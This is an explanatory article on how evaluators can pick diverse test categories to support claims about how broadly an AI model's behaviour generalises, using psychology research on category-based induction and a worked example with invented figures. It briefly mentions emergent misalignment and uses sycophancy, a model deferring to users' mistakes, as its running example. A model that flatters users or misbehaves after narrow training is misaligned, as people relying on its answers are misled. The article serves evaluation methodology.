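# Choosing diverse test categories to estimate how broadly a model's behaviour generalises

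## From a few tested categories to a claim about many

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI model by giving it items (questions, instructions or tasks) from different categories and scoring its answers. A test of a chatbot may include medical questions, programming problems and requests for verse, and the evaluator usually reports a score for each category. No test covers every category of request that a model will receive in use, so anyone who wants to know how the model behaves in general has to infer its behaviour in the untested categories from its behaviour in the tested ones.

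METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a well-known estimate that is easy to generalise beyond the categories tested. This estimate is a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a human professional needs) that the model completes with 50% probability. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly across domains. Partly for these reasons, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. An earlier METR post, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), had already listed the choice of task domain as an important limitation of the original estimate.

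Evaluators also need to generalise from a few categories to many when a behaviour is unwanted. In emergent misalignment, for instance, further training on one narrow task causes a model to misbehave on unrelated tasks. An evaluator who has seen this on two or three tasks wants to know how widely it occurs.

### The terms, and a running example

A *test category* is a subject, task type or domain whose items the evaluator scores together. Different papers call it a domain, a task or a topic. The *target population* is all the categories the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. A *generalisation claim* is a statement about untested categories based on results from tested ones.

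Evaluators often leave the target population unstated, which can spoil an otherwise careful measurement. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every evaluation should fit the template "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". One of its examples is a search chatbot that sometimes produces stereotypes. If its makers want to know how common these are in typical use, but collect their items by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, the estimate will be far too high. This can happen even when every answer is scored correctly, because the items come from a different population than the one the makers asked about.

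All numbers in the following example are invented. An evaluator wants to know how often a model agrees with a user's mistake, and the target population has six categories: medical advice, nutrition advice, legal advice, Python programming, SQL database queries and poetry. The table gives the similarity of each pair on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

| | Medical | Nutrition | Legal | Python | SQL | Poetry |
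|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1 | .8 | .5 | .1 | .1 | .2 |
| Nutrition | .8 | 1 | .4 | .1 | .1 | .2 |
| Legal | .5 | .4 | 1 | .1 | .1 | .2 |
| Python | .1 | .1 | .1 | 1 | .8 | .1 |
| SQL | .1 | .1 | .1 | .8 | 1 | .1 |
| Poetry | .2 | .2 | .2 | .1 | .1 | 1 |

The categories include a cluster of three kinds of advice, with legal advice somewhat apart from the other two, and a tight pair of coding categories. Poetry is not much like any of the others. A similarity of .8 means only that two categories are close together, not that the behaviour has an 80% chance of carrying over from one to the other. Whether closeness predicts shared behaviour in a model has to be tested separately.

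### The same form as an argument about robins

Psychologists have studied *category-based induction*, or property induction, for decades. It means inferring that a property found in some categories also holds in others, for example that sparrows have a property because robins have it. The *premise categories* are those the reasoner already knows have the property (robins), and the *conclusion categories* are those the reasoner extends it to (sparrows). In the running example, an evaluator finds the behaviour in medical advice and expects it in nutrition advice, so medical advice is the premise category and nutrition advice is the conclusion category.

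The conclusion can also be about a wider group that contains the premise's category. In *Category-based induction*, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues give the example of concluding that all bears love onions because grizzly bears do. They study the psychological strength of such arguments, which is how far believing the premises leads a person to believe the conclusion.

Some of the findings match what a careful evaluator would want. People are more willing to infer that a property of one category holds in another when the two are similar, which Heit (2000) lists first among the established results. People also find an argument weaker as its conclusion gets broader, which *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) attributes to the greater leap required. This is consistent with probability theory, since the behaviour cannot be more likely to occur in all six categories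 than in nutrition alone. They also judge arguments to be stronger when the premises are more varied, which is called the *diversity effect*. For example, they take lions and cows as better grounds for a claim about all mammals than lions and tigers.

Two limits of this parallel matter throughout. First, in the classic experiments a whole category either has the property or lacks it, whereas a model shows a behaviour at some rate, say in 30% of its answers on medical questions. An evaluator can turn the rate into a yes or no by setting a threshold, but the choice of threshold then affects the result. Second, and more seriously, the experiments measure what people find convincing, and they typically use made-up or unfamiliar properties so that nobody can check the conclusion against the facts. An argument that people find convincing may still lead to a false belief about a language model.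 The research gives a precise account of how the inference works and some hypotheses about when it should succeed, but no evidence that it does succeed for machines.

### Four claims that need different evidence

"The model agrees with users' mistakes in general" could mean several things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an all-knowing observer could write down the true rates, in per cent, for two models:

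| | Medical | Nutrition | Legal | Python | SQL | Poetry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 28 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The evaluator sees only the columns they test.

An evaluator might make a claim about the average rate over the population. For Model A this is 15% if every category counts equally. If 90% of real requests were about Python and SQL, in equal parts, and the other four categories shared the remaining 10% equally, the average would be about 4%. The evaluator therefore needs to define the population, decide how much weight each category gets, and test a set of categories that represents the population fairly, for instance one drawn at random. The average can be right even if the estimates for particular categories are wrong, such as too high for legal advice and too low for poetry, because errors in opposite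 directions can cancel.

A claim about the worst category gets no such help from cancellation. Model A's worst rate is 30%, twice its average, and a report that gave only the average would hide this. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against letting a single averaged risk score conceal a serious weakness. The warning there concerns different dimensions of evidence about a system, not categories of test items, but averaging does the same damage in both cases. Random choice is also poor at finding the worst case. An evaluator who draws three of the six categories at random will miss medical advice half the time, and one who draws ten categories from a hundred will miss the single worst one nine times in ten. A claim about the worst category therefore needs either a deliberate search for trouble or an argument that the rate cannot change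 much between a tested category and its neighbours. (The search would in turn ruin an estimate of the average, for the reason that red teaming does.)

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know where the behaviour stops, and this claim about a boundary is the one closest to the psychology research. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, treat the reasoner as choosing among hypotheses about the property's "true extension", meaning the exact set of categories that have it. If the evaluator tests medical and nutrition advice and finds the behaviour in both, the result fits the hypotheses "advice on health", "all advice" and "everything". More positive results within health advice would also fit all three. The evaluator can rule out some of these hypotheses by testing further out, and especially by finding a negative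 result near a positive one. The location of the boundary also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, Model A's behaviour reaches as far as poetry, and at 10% it stops at legal advice.

Boundaries of this sort occur in practice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research with language models, notes that people simulated with these models reproduced human behaviour in ultimatum games (where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses) and in Milgram's obedience experiments. But they did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many independent guesses is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. The proposed explanation is that the models do well where people follow a shared social script and badly where people need to vary independently. That rule is plausible, but many other rules would also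 fit two successes and one failure.

The last claim is a ranking, that Model B agrees with mistakes less than Model A. A ranking can hold even when the rates change, because a category that raises every model's rate by the same amount leaves their order the same. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews a study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order didn't change. Other studies in the same review found nearly perfect agreement in rank on other image-classification problems. All of this evidence is from image classification, however, so the tested and untested problems were fairly similar.

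*Pander Score* (2026) measures sycophancy, a behaviour like the one in the example, as the degree to which a model defers to a user's beliefs. In conversational prompts, 138 pairs of models differed significantly, and leaving out any one of the seven domains reversed none of these differences. This is good evidence that no single domain drives the ranking, but weaker evidence about an eighth domain, because the score in each check still combines six domains.

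Model B is better than model A on average and in all three kinds of advice, but A is better in Python, SQL and poetry. An evaluator who tests only the coding categories will rank them in the wrong order and be very confident in the result. To support a ranking, the evaluator needs evidence that the *difference* between the models keeps the same sign across categories, and knowing how either model's own rate varies is neither necessary nor enough to show this.

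### Why more items in one category do not help

An evaluator with a tight schedule might test Model A only on medical advice and try to compensate by asking many questions. With 100 questions, a result near 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.9 points. The larger sample gives a precise estimate of Model A's rate on medical questions, but that rate is still about double the population average of 15%.

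The error has two parts. The first is the gap between the observed rate and the model's true rate in medical advice, which shrinks as more items are tested. The second is the gap between the true rate in medical advice and the average over all six categories. This second gap stays at 15 points however many medical items are tested, and its size can't be estimated from the medical results. A reader can easily assume that the narrow margin of error covers both parts, when it covers only the first.

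*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a related distinction. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, it separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. But the wider universe still contains only questions like those in the benchmark, so a test of medical advice would support a conclusion only about further medical questions.

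Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the same limit, but their terms are slightly confusing here because a generalisation claim, as defined above, involves what they call an "extrapolation inference". This is an inference to other benchmarks. It requires that performance hold up across the related problems, which somebody has to check on those problems, and sample size is not one of its conditions. A large enough sample is one of the conditions for their "generalization inference", which goes from the test items to new items from the same source.

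*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces criticism of one form of this mistake in psychology to Clark, who in 1973 described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers tested people on a particular list of words and then drew conclusions about language, without allowing for the fact that other words might have given different results. *The generalizability crisis* extends the criticism to much of psychology. Researchers routinely treat their participants as a sample from a larger group, but seldom do the same for their stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalise over those too. Evaluators make the mistake Clark described when they compute a margin of error from items and then draw conclusions about categories.

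*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. It measures reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Each source of variation averages out only when the evaluator adds more of that source, so adding tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks but not the error from the choice of benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The limit in that case was the small number of scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), so the example illustrates the principle but is not a result about categories.

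They also found that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These projections come from a statistical model that assumes the benchmarks are about equally informative. They concern only the order of the models, so they support using more benchmarks for ranking claims but don't show whether it helps with the other three kinds of claim.

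Testing more items in a category helps when the result for that category is itself uncertain. If the evaluator has asked Model A only ten medical questions, they hardly know how it behaves on medical questions, and a hundred more will help. After that, any inference from the medical result to nutrition or SQL depends on an assumption about how the categories are related. In the running example, the similarity table supplies that assumption, with .8 between medical and nutrition advice and .1 between medical advice and SQL. The 30% medical result, however precisely measured, is therefore a fair guide to nutrition advice but almost no guide to SQL.

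## How similarity and coverage make diverse examples stronger evidence

The similarity table compares categories two at a time. An evaluator who has found the behaviour in both medical advice and Python also needs a rule for generalising from both results to a third category, or to all six. Osherson and colleagues proposed the *similarity-coverage model* in 1990 to describe how people do this. It explains why people usually find varied examples more convincing than similar ones, and when they don't.

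### The similarity-coverage model

In the model, the strength of an argument depends on two terms, similarity and coverage. The similarity term is the similarity between the conclusion category and the premise category closest to it. Suppose the evaluator has found the behaviour in medical and nutrition advice and wants to know whether it extends to legal advice. Medical advice has a similarity of .5 to legal advice and nutrition advice has a similarity of .4, so the similarity term is .5 and nutrition advice adds nothing to it.

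The coverage term measures how well the premises represent a wider group, called the *including category*. This is the lowest-level category that contains all the premises and the conclusion, such as birds for robins and sparrows, or animals for robins and squirrels. Coverage is the average similarity between each member of this category and the premise most similar to it. A member that is itself a premise scores 1.

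In symbols, with premise categories P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion category C:

strength = a × similarity + (1 − a) × coverage

similarity = the largest of sim(P₁, C), …, sim(Pₙ, C)

coverage = the average, over every member g of the including category, of the largest of sim(P₁, g), …, sim(Pₙ, g)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the similarity term matters relative to coverage. If the conclusion is about the whole including category ("all birds"), the two terms are the same average, so the strength of the argument equals its coverage whatever the value of a.

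### A broad claim and a narrow claim

Suppose the evaluator wants to conclude that the behaviour occurs in all six categories of the running example, but can test only two. The table shows how similar each category is to the nearest tested one, for two possible test pairs.

| Tested pair | Medical | Nutrition | Legal | Python | SQL | Poetry | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and nutrition | 1 | 1 | .5 | .1 | .1 | .2 | .48 |
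| Medical and Python | 1 | .8 | .5 | 1 | .8 | .2 | .72 |

Medical advice alone has a coverage of .45. Adding nutrition advice raises this only to .48, because medical advice already represented nutrition fairly well. Adding Python instead raises it to .72, because Python also represents SQL. Testing all three kinds of advice gives only .57, so two dissimilar categories cover more here than three similar ones.

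However, a diverse pair of categories can still have low coverage. Python and poetry have a similarity of .1, the same as medical advice and Python, but together they cover only .57 of the population. Poetry is unlike all the other categories, so testing it gives little evidence about them. An evaluator who picked the two least similar categories could choose either pair.

When the conclusion is about legal advice alone, the including category for medical and nutrition advice shrinks to the three kinds of advice. The pair's coverage of that smaller category is (1 + 1 + .5) / 3, or .83. With the weight a set at .5, the strength is .5 × .5 + .5 × .83 = .67. For medical advice and Python, the including category is still all six, so the coverage is .72 and the strength is .61. The similar pair is therefore stronger evidence for this conclusion, and would be at any weight below 1, because both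 pairs have the same similarity term.

The value of diversity therefore depends on the scope of the claim. Testing Python helps support a claim about the whole population but adds nothing to a claim about legal advice. If a report describes its test set only as "diverse", readers still need to know the range of categories the set was supposed to represent.

This result also depends on treating "advice" as a category. If the evaluator recognised no group between the single categories and the full six, the including category would be all six in both cases. The similar pair's strength for legal advice would then drop to .49, below the diverse pair's .61, even though the similarities in the table would be unchanged. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, points out that different people may think of different including categories for the same argument. People reasoning about birds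 and mammals can at least use a familiar hierarchy, but an evaluator sorting chatbot requests has to create one and justify it.

### What the experiments found

Osherson and colleagues tested the model by giving adults pairs of written arguments about animals and asking which was stronger. The arguments used unfamiliar properties, such as using serotonin as a neurotransmitter. People tended to find the argument from robins to sparrows stronger than the one from robins to geese, as the similarity term predicts. The model accounted for 13 such regularities and for the numerical results of several experiments.

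The diversity effect was one of the regularities, and it appeared for both general conclusions and conclusions about a single kind of animal. Heit illustrates the model's explanation with dogs, cats and elephants. Small mammals tend to resemble both dogs and cats, so learning that cats share a property with dogs adds little. Elephants resemble a different set of mammals, so they extend the coverage.

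People also look for diverse evidence when they can choose what to test, which is closer to an evaluator's position. In a 1995 experiment by López that Heit reviews, people learned that lions had some property and wanted to know whether all mammals had it. They could test either leopards or goats, and they consistently preferred goats.

This preference has a good justification that doesn't depend on what people find convincing. Heit cites the philosopher Carl Hempel, who argued that varied experiments suit a scientist who is trying to prove a theory false. In the earlier table of invented rates, an evaluator who tests Model A on medical and nutrition advice gets 30% and 28%, and has no hint that the behaviour almost disappears in coding. An evaluator who tests medical advice and Python gets 30% and 2%, and will not claim that the behaviour is equally common everywhere. The similarity-coverage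 model describes only arguments in which every premise category has the property, so the evaluator can't use it to interpret the 2%, even though the chance of getting such a result is much of the reason for testing Python.

*Number of premises.* Osherson and colleagues found that more premises generally made an argument stronger. The similarity-coverage model predicts this as long as the smallest category that includes the premises and conclusion stays the same, because an extra premise can only bring members of that category closer to their nearest premise. Nisbett and colleagues had found in 1983 that the size of the benefit depends on how uniform people believe the population to be. When they told people that 1, 3 or 20 members of an imaginary tribe were obese, estimates of obesity in the whole tribe generally rose with the number. But when people were told that a sample of an imaginary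 substance conducted electricity, one sample was enough for them to generalise to nearly all of the substance. The model captures this difference only in part, since it would make the same prediction for the tribe's obesity as for their skin colour.

Children's answers offer some support for the idea that finding the wider category that includes the premises and the conclusion is a separate mental step. López and colleagues found in 1992 that nine-year-olds preferred five premise animals to three when the conclusion was about all animals, but not when it was about bears, where they had to think of the wider category themselves. The children's preference for diverse premises followed the same pattern. But Heit and Hahn found diversity effects in children of five to eight using pictures of dolls and hats, so the earlier failures may have been due more to the animal questions than to a missing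 ability.

An argument from a typical member of a group is usually stronger than one from an unusual member. Rips found this in 1975 by asking people to suppose that every member of one species on a small island had a new disease, and to judge what proportion of another species would have it. Their estimates for other birds were higher when the diseased species was blue jays than when it was geese. How typical the other species was made no difference.

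The coverage term predicts both results. With a single premise, coverage is that premise's average similarity to the members of the group, which is one measure of how typical it is. It doesn't depend on which member the conclusion is about. In the running example, medical advice is the most typical of the six categories, with a coverage of .45, and poetry is the least typical, with .30. An evaluator who can test only one category should therefore prefer medical advice, but the gain is small compared with the gain from adding a well-chosen second category.

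Adding a premise sometimes makes an argument weaker, an effect called premise non-monotonicity. People judged "flies require trace amounts of magnesium for reproduction, therefore bees do" to be stronger than the same argument with orangutans as an extra premise. Osherson and colleagues explain that adding orangutans widens the including category from insects to animals, and that flies and orangutans represent animals less well than flies represent insects. Later researchers found the same effect in Korean undergraduates.

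The same thing happens in the running example. With medical advice as the only premise, the argument for legal advice has a strength of .63. If the evaluator then finds the behaviour in Python too, the strength falls to .61. The similarity term is still .5, but the coverage term drops from .77, calculated over the advice categories, to .72, calculated over all six categories.

Evaluators shouldn't lower their estimates as people do here without a further reason. Finding the behaviour in Python as well would not ordinarily make it less likely in legal advice. It could if the new result changed what the evaluator believed about the cause of the behaviour. Bayesian accounts can represent such a change, since they treat the reasoner as weighing hypotheses about which categories share the property. In the similarity-coverage model, the drop in argument strength comes only from averaging over a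 larger group.

People also make a related error called the *inclusion fallacy*. They judged the argument from robins to all birds to be stronger than the argument from robins to ostriches, even though whatever is true of all birds is true of ostriches. The model reproduces this error. With medical advice as the only premise, the strength is .45 for all six categories but only .33 for poetry alone. The strength should therefore not be read as a probability, since these values would be impossible, though it may describe human judgement quite accurately. For an evaluator, the useful part of the model is the coverage score, which can be used to compare sets of test categories for the same population.

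### A rival model that needs no including category

The most awkward part of the similarity-coverage model is that it needs an including category, and Steven Sloman proposed a model that doesn't. His *feature-based model*, published in full in 1993, represents every category as a list of features. An argument is stronger when the premise categories share more of the conclusion category's features. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, describe the model as a small network with one input for each feature and one output for the property.

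Every feature starts with a weight of 0. The network then takes in the premises one at a time, and for each feature that the premise category has, the weight w changes as follows:

new w = w + (1 − w) × (1 − activation of the premise category)

If features are either present or absent, a category's activation is the sum of the weights on its features divided by the number of features it has. After the network has been trained on all the premises, the activation of the conclusion category is the strength of the argument. In the learning rule, the factor (1 − w) keeps every weight between 0 and 1. The other factor, one minus the activation, makes the weights change less when the premise category is already strongly activated.

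Suppose every category in the running example has ten features, and a similarity of .5 means that two categories share five features. The network first takes in medical advice, which gives each of its ten features a weight of 1. Legal advice shares five of them, so the argument from medical to legal advice has a strength of .5.

Nutrition advice shares eight features with medical advice, so its activation is already .8 and its two new features get a weight of only .2. At most one of these can also belong to legal advice, given the similarities in the table, so the strength rises to .52 at best. Python shares one feature with medical advice, so its activation is .1 and its nine new features get a weight of .9. It also has one feature in common with legal advice. If medical advice has that feature too, the strength stays at .5. If medical advice lacks it, the strength rises to .59. (The order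 of the premises also affects these numbers, which is an odd property in a rule for weighing evidence.)

Diverse premises therefore have an advantage in this model because they add more new features, and the network gives more weight to features it did not predict.

### Where the two models disagree

The two models can rank pairs of categories differently in the legal advice example. The similarity-coverage model ranks medical and nutrition advice above medical advice and Python. The feature-based model ranks the pair with Python higher if Python shares a feature with legal advice that medical advice lacks, such as a reliance on exact wording. The similarity table can't settle this because it records how much two categories have in common, but not which features they share. An evaluator would have to explain why a coding category should be informative about law, and could then check whether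 the shared feature matters for the behaviour.

The two models also differ on whether adding a premise can weaken an argument. In the feature-based model it can't, because a later premise never lowers a weight. Sloman and Wisniewski admit that such weakening, called non-monotonicity, is the only one of twelve phenomena that the model doesn't explain. They suggest making old weights decay each time the network takes in a premise, but they present this as only one of several possible repairs.

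Other results favour the feature-based model. Most people found the argument from foxes and deer to weasels stronger than the one from foxes and rhinos to weasels, although foxes and rhinos are the more diverse pair. In the feature-based model, rhinos add little because they share so few features with weasels. Coverage would favour the argument with rhinos, since the including category is mammals in both arguments and foxes are presumably the nearest premise to weasels. As in the legal advice example, a distant category can improve coverage of a whole population and still be irrelevant to one member of it.

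The two models also make different predictions about typicality. If two premise categories are equally similar to the conclusion category but only one is typical of the wider group, the similarity-coverage model predicts a stronger argument from the typical one. The feature-based model predicts no difference if both share the same number of features with the conclusion category. Rips found that typicality contributed to argument strength separately from similarity, which favours the similarity-coverage model. But real animals have so many features that it is hard to be sure the similarities were equal.

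In *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories*, Morgan and Johansen (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the categories. They showed people pictures of rocket ships that differed in four features, such as the width of the wings. One rocket in each category had all the typical features and another had only two of them, and each had a different hidden part. People then saw a new rocket that shared three features with each of these two, and chose which hidden part it would have. They did not prefer the typical rocket's part, and the statistical analysis gave evidence that typicality had no effect. This is evidence against a separate role for typicality, though choosing a part for a rocket with four features is a much simpler task than judging a disease in birds. The finding gives evaluators a reason not to pick a "representative" category and assume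 that its result will carry over well to every other one.

The models also disagree about arguments whose conclusions follow with certainty. People find the argument from animals to mammals stronger than the one from animals to reptiles. The similarity-coverage model gives both arguments the maximum strength, but the feature-based model correctly predicts the error, because mammals share more features with people's idea of an animal than reptiles do. Sloman (1998), in *CATEGORICAL INFERENCE IS NOT A TREE*, reports five experiments in which people did not consistently apply the rule that members of a category inherit its properties. Heit adds that people can avoid such errors if the experimenter reminds them that one category includes the other, for example that all sparrows are animals.

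Neither model describes people's judgements better in every respect. The feature-based model has one adjustable parameter, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at between .59 and .97 across five sets of data on mammals. It explains several errors that the similarity-coverage model misses, but the similarity-coverage model explains non-monotonicity. To use the similarity-coverage model, evaluators need a similarity for each pair of categories and a hierarchy to place the categories in. For the feature-based model, they need a list of features for every category but no hierarchy.

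Both models also leave out the property itself. Sloman and Wisniewski tested more familiar properties by asking 48 students about claims such as "wolves have dark tongues, therefore German shepherds do". Similarity still predicted how likely people thought the conclusion was, after allowing for how likely they had thought it beforehand. The correlation was about .4, whether or not people could explain why the animals would have the property, so similarity accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in people's answers.

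Similarity and coverage don't take into account which property is being generalised. In Heit's example, a burglary at a neighbour's house makes your own seem more at risk, but the neighbour painting that house blue doesn't make yours any more likely to turn blue, even though the two houses are equally close in both cases. Likewise, in the running example, the similarity of .8 between medical and nutrition advice and the coverage of .72 would be the same whether the evaluator was studying agreement with users' mistakes, invented citations or refusals to answer.

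## How the way examples were chosen changes what they show

The coverage of two test categories also stays the same however the evaluator chose them. Suppose a report says a model agreed with users' mistakes on medical advice and on nutrition advice. The evaluator may have picked these two categories before running any test, or may have tested all six and reported only two where the behaviour appeared. Under the similarity-coverage model, the evidence is equally strong in both cases, but a reader should draw different conclusions about Python in each.

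Bayesian accounts of induction can represent this difference. Each of the reasoner's hypotheses about which categories have the property has a *prior*, which is its probability before any examples come in, and a *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these particular examples if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines the two:

probability of h given the examples = (likelihood under h × prior of h) / (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

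The way someone chose the examples affects the likelihood, and through it the conclusion.

### Strong and weak sampling

Under *weak sampling*, someone chooses examples without regard to whether they have the property, then finds out whether they do. Under *strong sampling*, they choose examples because they have the property. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee) gives the usual simple likelihood for each. Under weak sampling, all hypotheses that fit the examples have the same likelihood, and the rest have a likelihood of 0. Under strong sampling, a hypothesis that fits gives each example a likelihood of 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of things that would have the property if the hypothesis were true.

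Suppose a reader considers only two hypotheses for the running example, "advice only" (three categories) and "all six", and gives them equal priors. The report's examples are medical and nutrition advice. Strong sampling treats the examples as random draws, without replacement, from the categories with the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs only in advice, the chance of drawing medical and then nutrition advice is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If it occurs in all six categories, the chance is 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30. The odds are 5 to 1 in favour of "advice only".

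Under weak sampling, the evaluator picked the two categories before checking for the behaviour. They were equally likely to pick this pair under either hypothesis and would have found the behaviour in both categories, so the odds stay even. If the behaviour instead appears in medical advice and Python, that rules out "advice only" and leaves only "all six" under either kind of sampling.

The table gives the probability of "all six" after different sets of positive examples.

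| Examples with the behaviour | Strong sampling | Weak sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 33% | 50% |
| Medical and nutrition | 17% | 50% |
| Medical, nutrition and legal | 5% | 50% |
| Medical and Python | 100% | 100% |

The strong-sampling column illustrates the *size principle*. The smallest hypothesis that fits the examples gains the most, and it gains more with each further example that fits it. The effect can be very large when the hypotheses differ greatly in size. Hayes and colleagues consider a case where the examples are a dog and a wolf. With 36 species of canine and 5,000 of mammal, strong sampling favours "canines" over "mammals" by almost 20,000 to 1.

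The size principle also explains why an extra positive example can reasonably weaken a broad claim. People are less convinced that all mammals share a property of grizzly bears when they are told that black bears have it too. According to Hayes and colleagues, Ransom and others showed that this effect follows from strong sampling and can reverse when people are encouraged to assume weak sampling. In the table, adding nutrition to medical advice halves the probability of "all six".

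The 5 to 1 odds depend on which hypotheses the reader considers. If the reader adds "health advice only", which covers two categories, and gives all three hypotheses the same prior, the odds become 15 to 5 to 1. The leading hypothesis is now that the behaviour doesn't extend to legal advice. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe the extreme case. If every possible set of things were a hypothesis with the same prior, the size principle would always favour the set containing only the examples, and nobody could generalise. So the reader also needs a prior view of which groupings are natural, which the sampling assumption doesn't provide.

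Real examples often fall somewhere between strong and weak sampling. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone in Australia who is learning how strong beer is. The first four glasses all have about 4.6% alcohol, but two are the same brand and all four are Australian, so they are much weaker evidence about beer in general than four independent draws would be. Their model therefore treats each example as strongly sampled with probability θ and as uninformative otherwise:

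likelihood of one example = (1 − θ) / N + θ / |h|

where N is the number of things that could have come up. In the running example N is 6. This formula allows the same category to come up twice, so full strong sampling (θ = 1) gives odds of 4 to 1 for "advice only", a little below the earlier 5 to 1. With θ at .5 the odds are 2.25 to 1. A reader might choose a value like this if the same person wrote the medical and nutrition questions from the same source material. In two experiments by Navarro and colleagues, most people's answers fitted some mixture of strong and weak sampling, though the mixture varied a lot from person to person.

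### Why diversity matters less when the examples are random

Replacing nutrition advice with Python raises the probability of "all six" from 17% to 100% under strong sampling and from 50% to 100% under weak sampling. Diverse examples are better evidence for the broad claim in both cases because they rule out the narrow hypothesis. The advantage is smaller under weak sampling because similar examples leave the broad claim's probability unchanged, whereas under strong sampling they lower it.

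Hayes and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. They recruited American adults online and analysed the answers of 184, half in each of two groups. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, arguments with three premises and a conclusion about a general group, such as all mammals. Some premises were diverse (dogs, rats and whales) and some were similar (rabbits, raccoons and squirrels), and the two kinds were matched for how typical the animals were. The strong-sampling group read that someone had picked the examples to show the variety of living things with the property. The weak-sampling group read that a student had opened a book at random pages and noted the first three living things and whether each had the property. To make this believable, this group also saw arguments with jumbled premises, in which some of the living things lacked the property.

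Across both groups, diverse premises got an average rating of 5.08 and similar premises 4.48. Across both kinds of premise, the average was 5.23 in the weak-sampling group and 4.33 in the strong-sampling group. The diversity effect was smaller under weak sampling, as the Bayesian account predicts, and the data were 36 times more likely if the groups differed in this way than if they did not. But the weak-sampling group still showed the effect, and the data were 136 times more likely if that group had an effect than if it had none.

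People drew broader conclusions from random examples than from carefully chosen ones. In the running example, the 50% under weak sampling is just the prior, which the examples haven't changed. The figure is lower under strong sampling because similar examples are then evidence that the property doesn't extend far beyond them.

The experiment has a weakness as a test of strong sampling specifically. Someone who wanted to show the variety of animals with a property would not pick rabbits, raccoons and squirrels if whales had it too. A set of similar animals chosen for that purpose therefore counts more heavily against the broad conclusion than one drawn at random from the animals with the property. Hayes and colleagues accept that random and helpful choice can lead to different inferences, but argue that the distinction isn't crucial for the diversity effect. The direction of their result seems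 reliable, but its size may partly reflect the wording. Around 30% of the strong-sampling group showed little or no diversity effect, so a report can't assume that all its readers will make the inference.

### Suspicious coincidences

The best-known evidence for the size principle comes from word-learning experiments. Someone who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep" can't tell whether the word means Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the next two feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings still fit. But it would be a strange coincidence for three randomly chosen dogs all to be Dalmatians, so the narrow meaning looks more likely. Researchers call this narrowing the *suspicious-coincidence effect*.

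Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults one or three examples of a new word and asked them to pick out the other objects it applied to from 24 pictures. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, people chose 76% of the pictures that matched at the middle level, such as other dogs. After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16%. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, vegetable or vehicle, they chose 91%. The second and third Dalmatians ruled out no meaning that the first had allowed, so a learner who only eliminated hypotheses would have had no reason to narrow the word's meaning.

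Spencer and colleagues challenged this in 2011, finding that the effect reversed when people saw the examples one after another instead of all together. They proposed that the effect came from memory and direct comparison of the pictures. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying four details that differed between the earlier studies. They reproduced both results. Exact copies of Xu and Tenenbaum's method gave large effects of 1.27 and 1.20 standard deviations, and an exact copy of Spencer's gave a reversed effect of −0.43.

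But of the four details, only the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. The effect was large when people saw the single examples first, whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence, and it disappeared or slightly reversed when the sets of three came first. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three green peppers treated the later single pepper as a fourth example, and so interpreted it narrowly too. *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015) avoided most of this carry-over by using different people for different conditions. It found the effect with both kinds of timing, and even when the three examples were identical.

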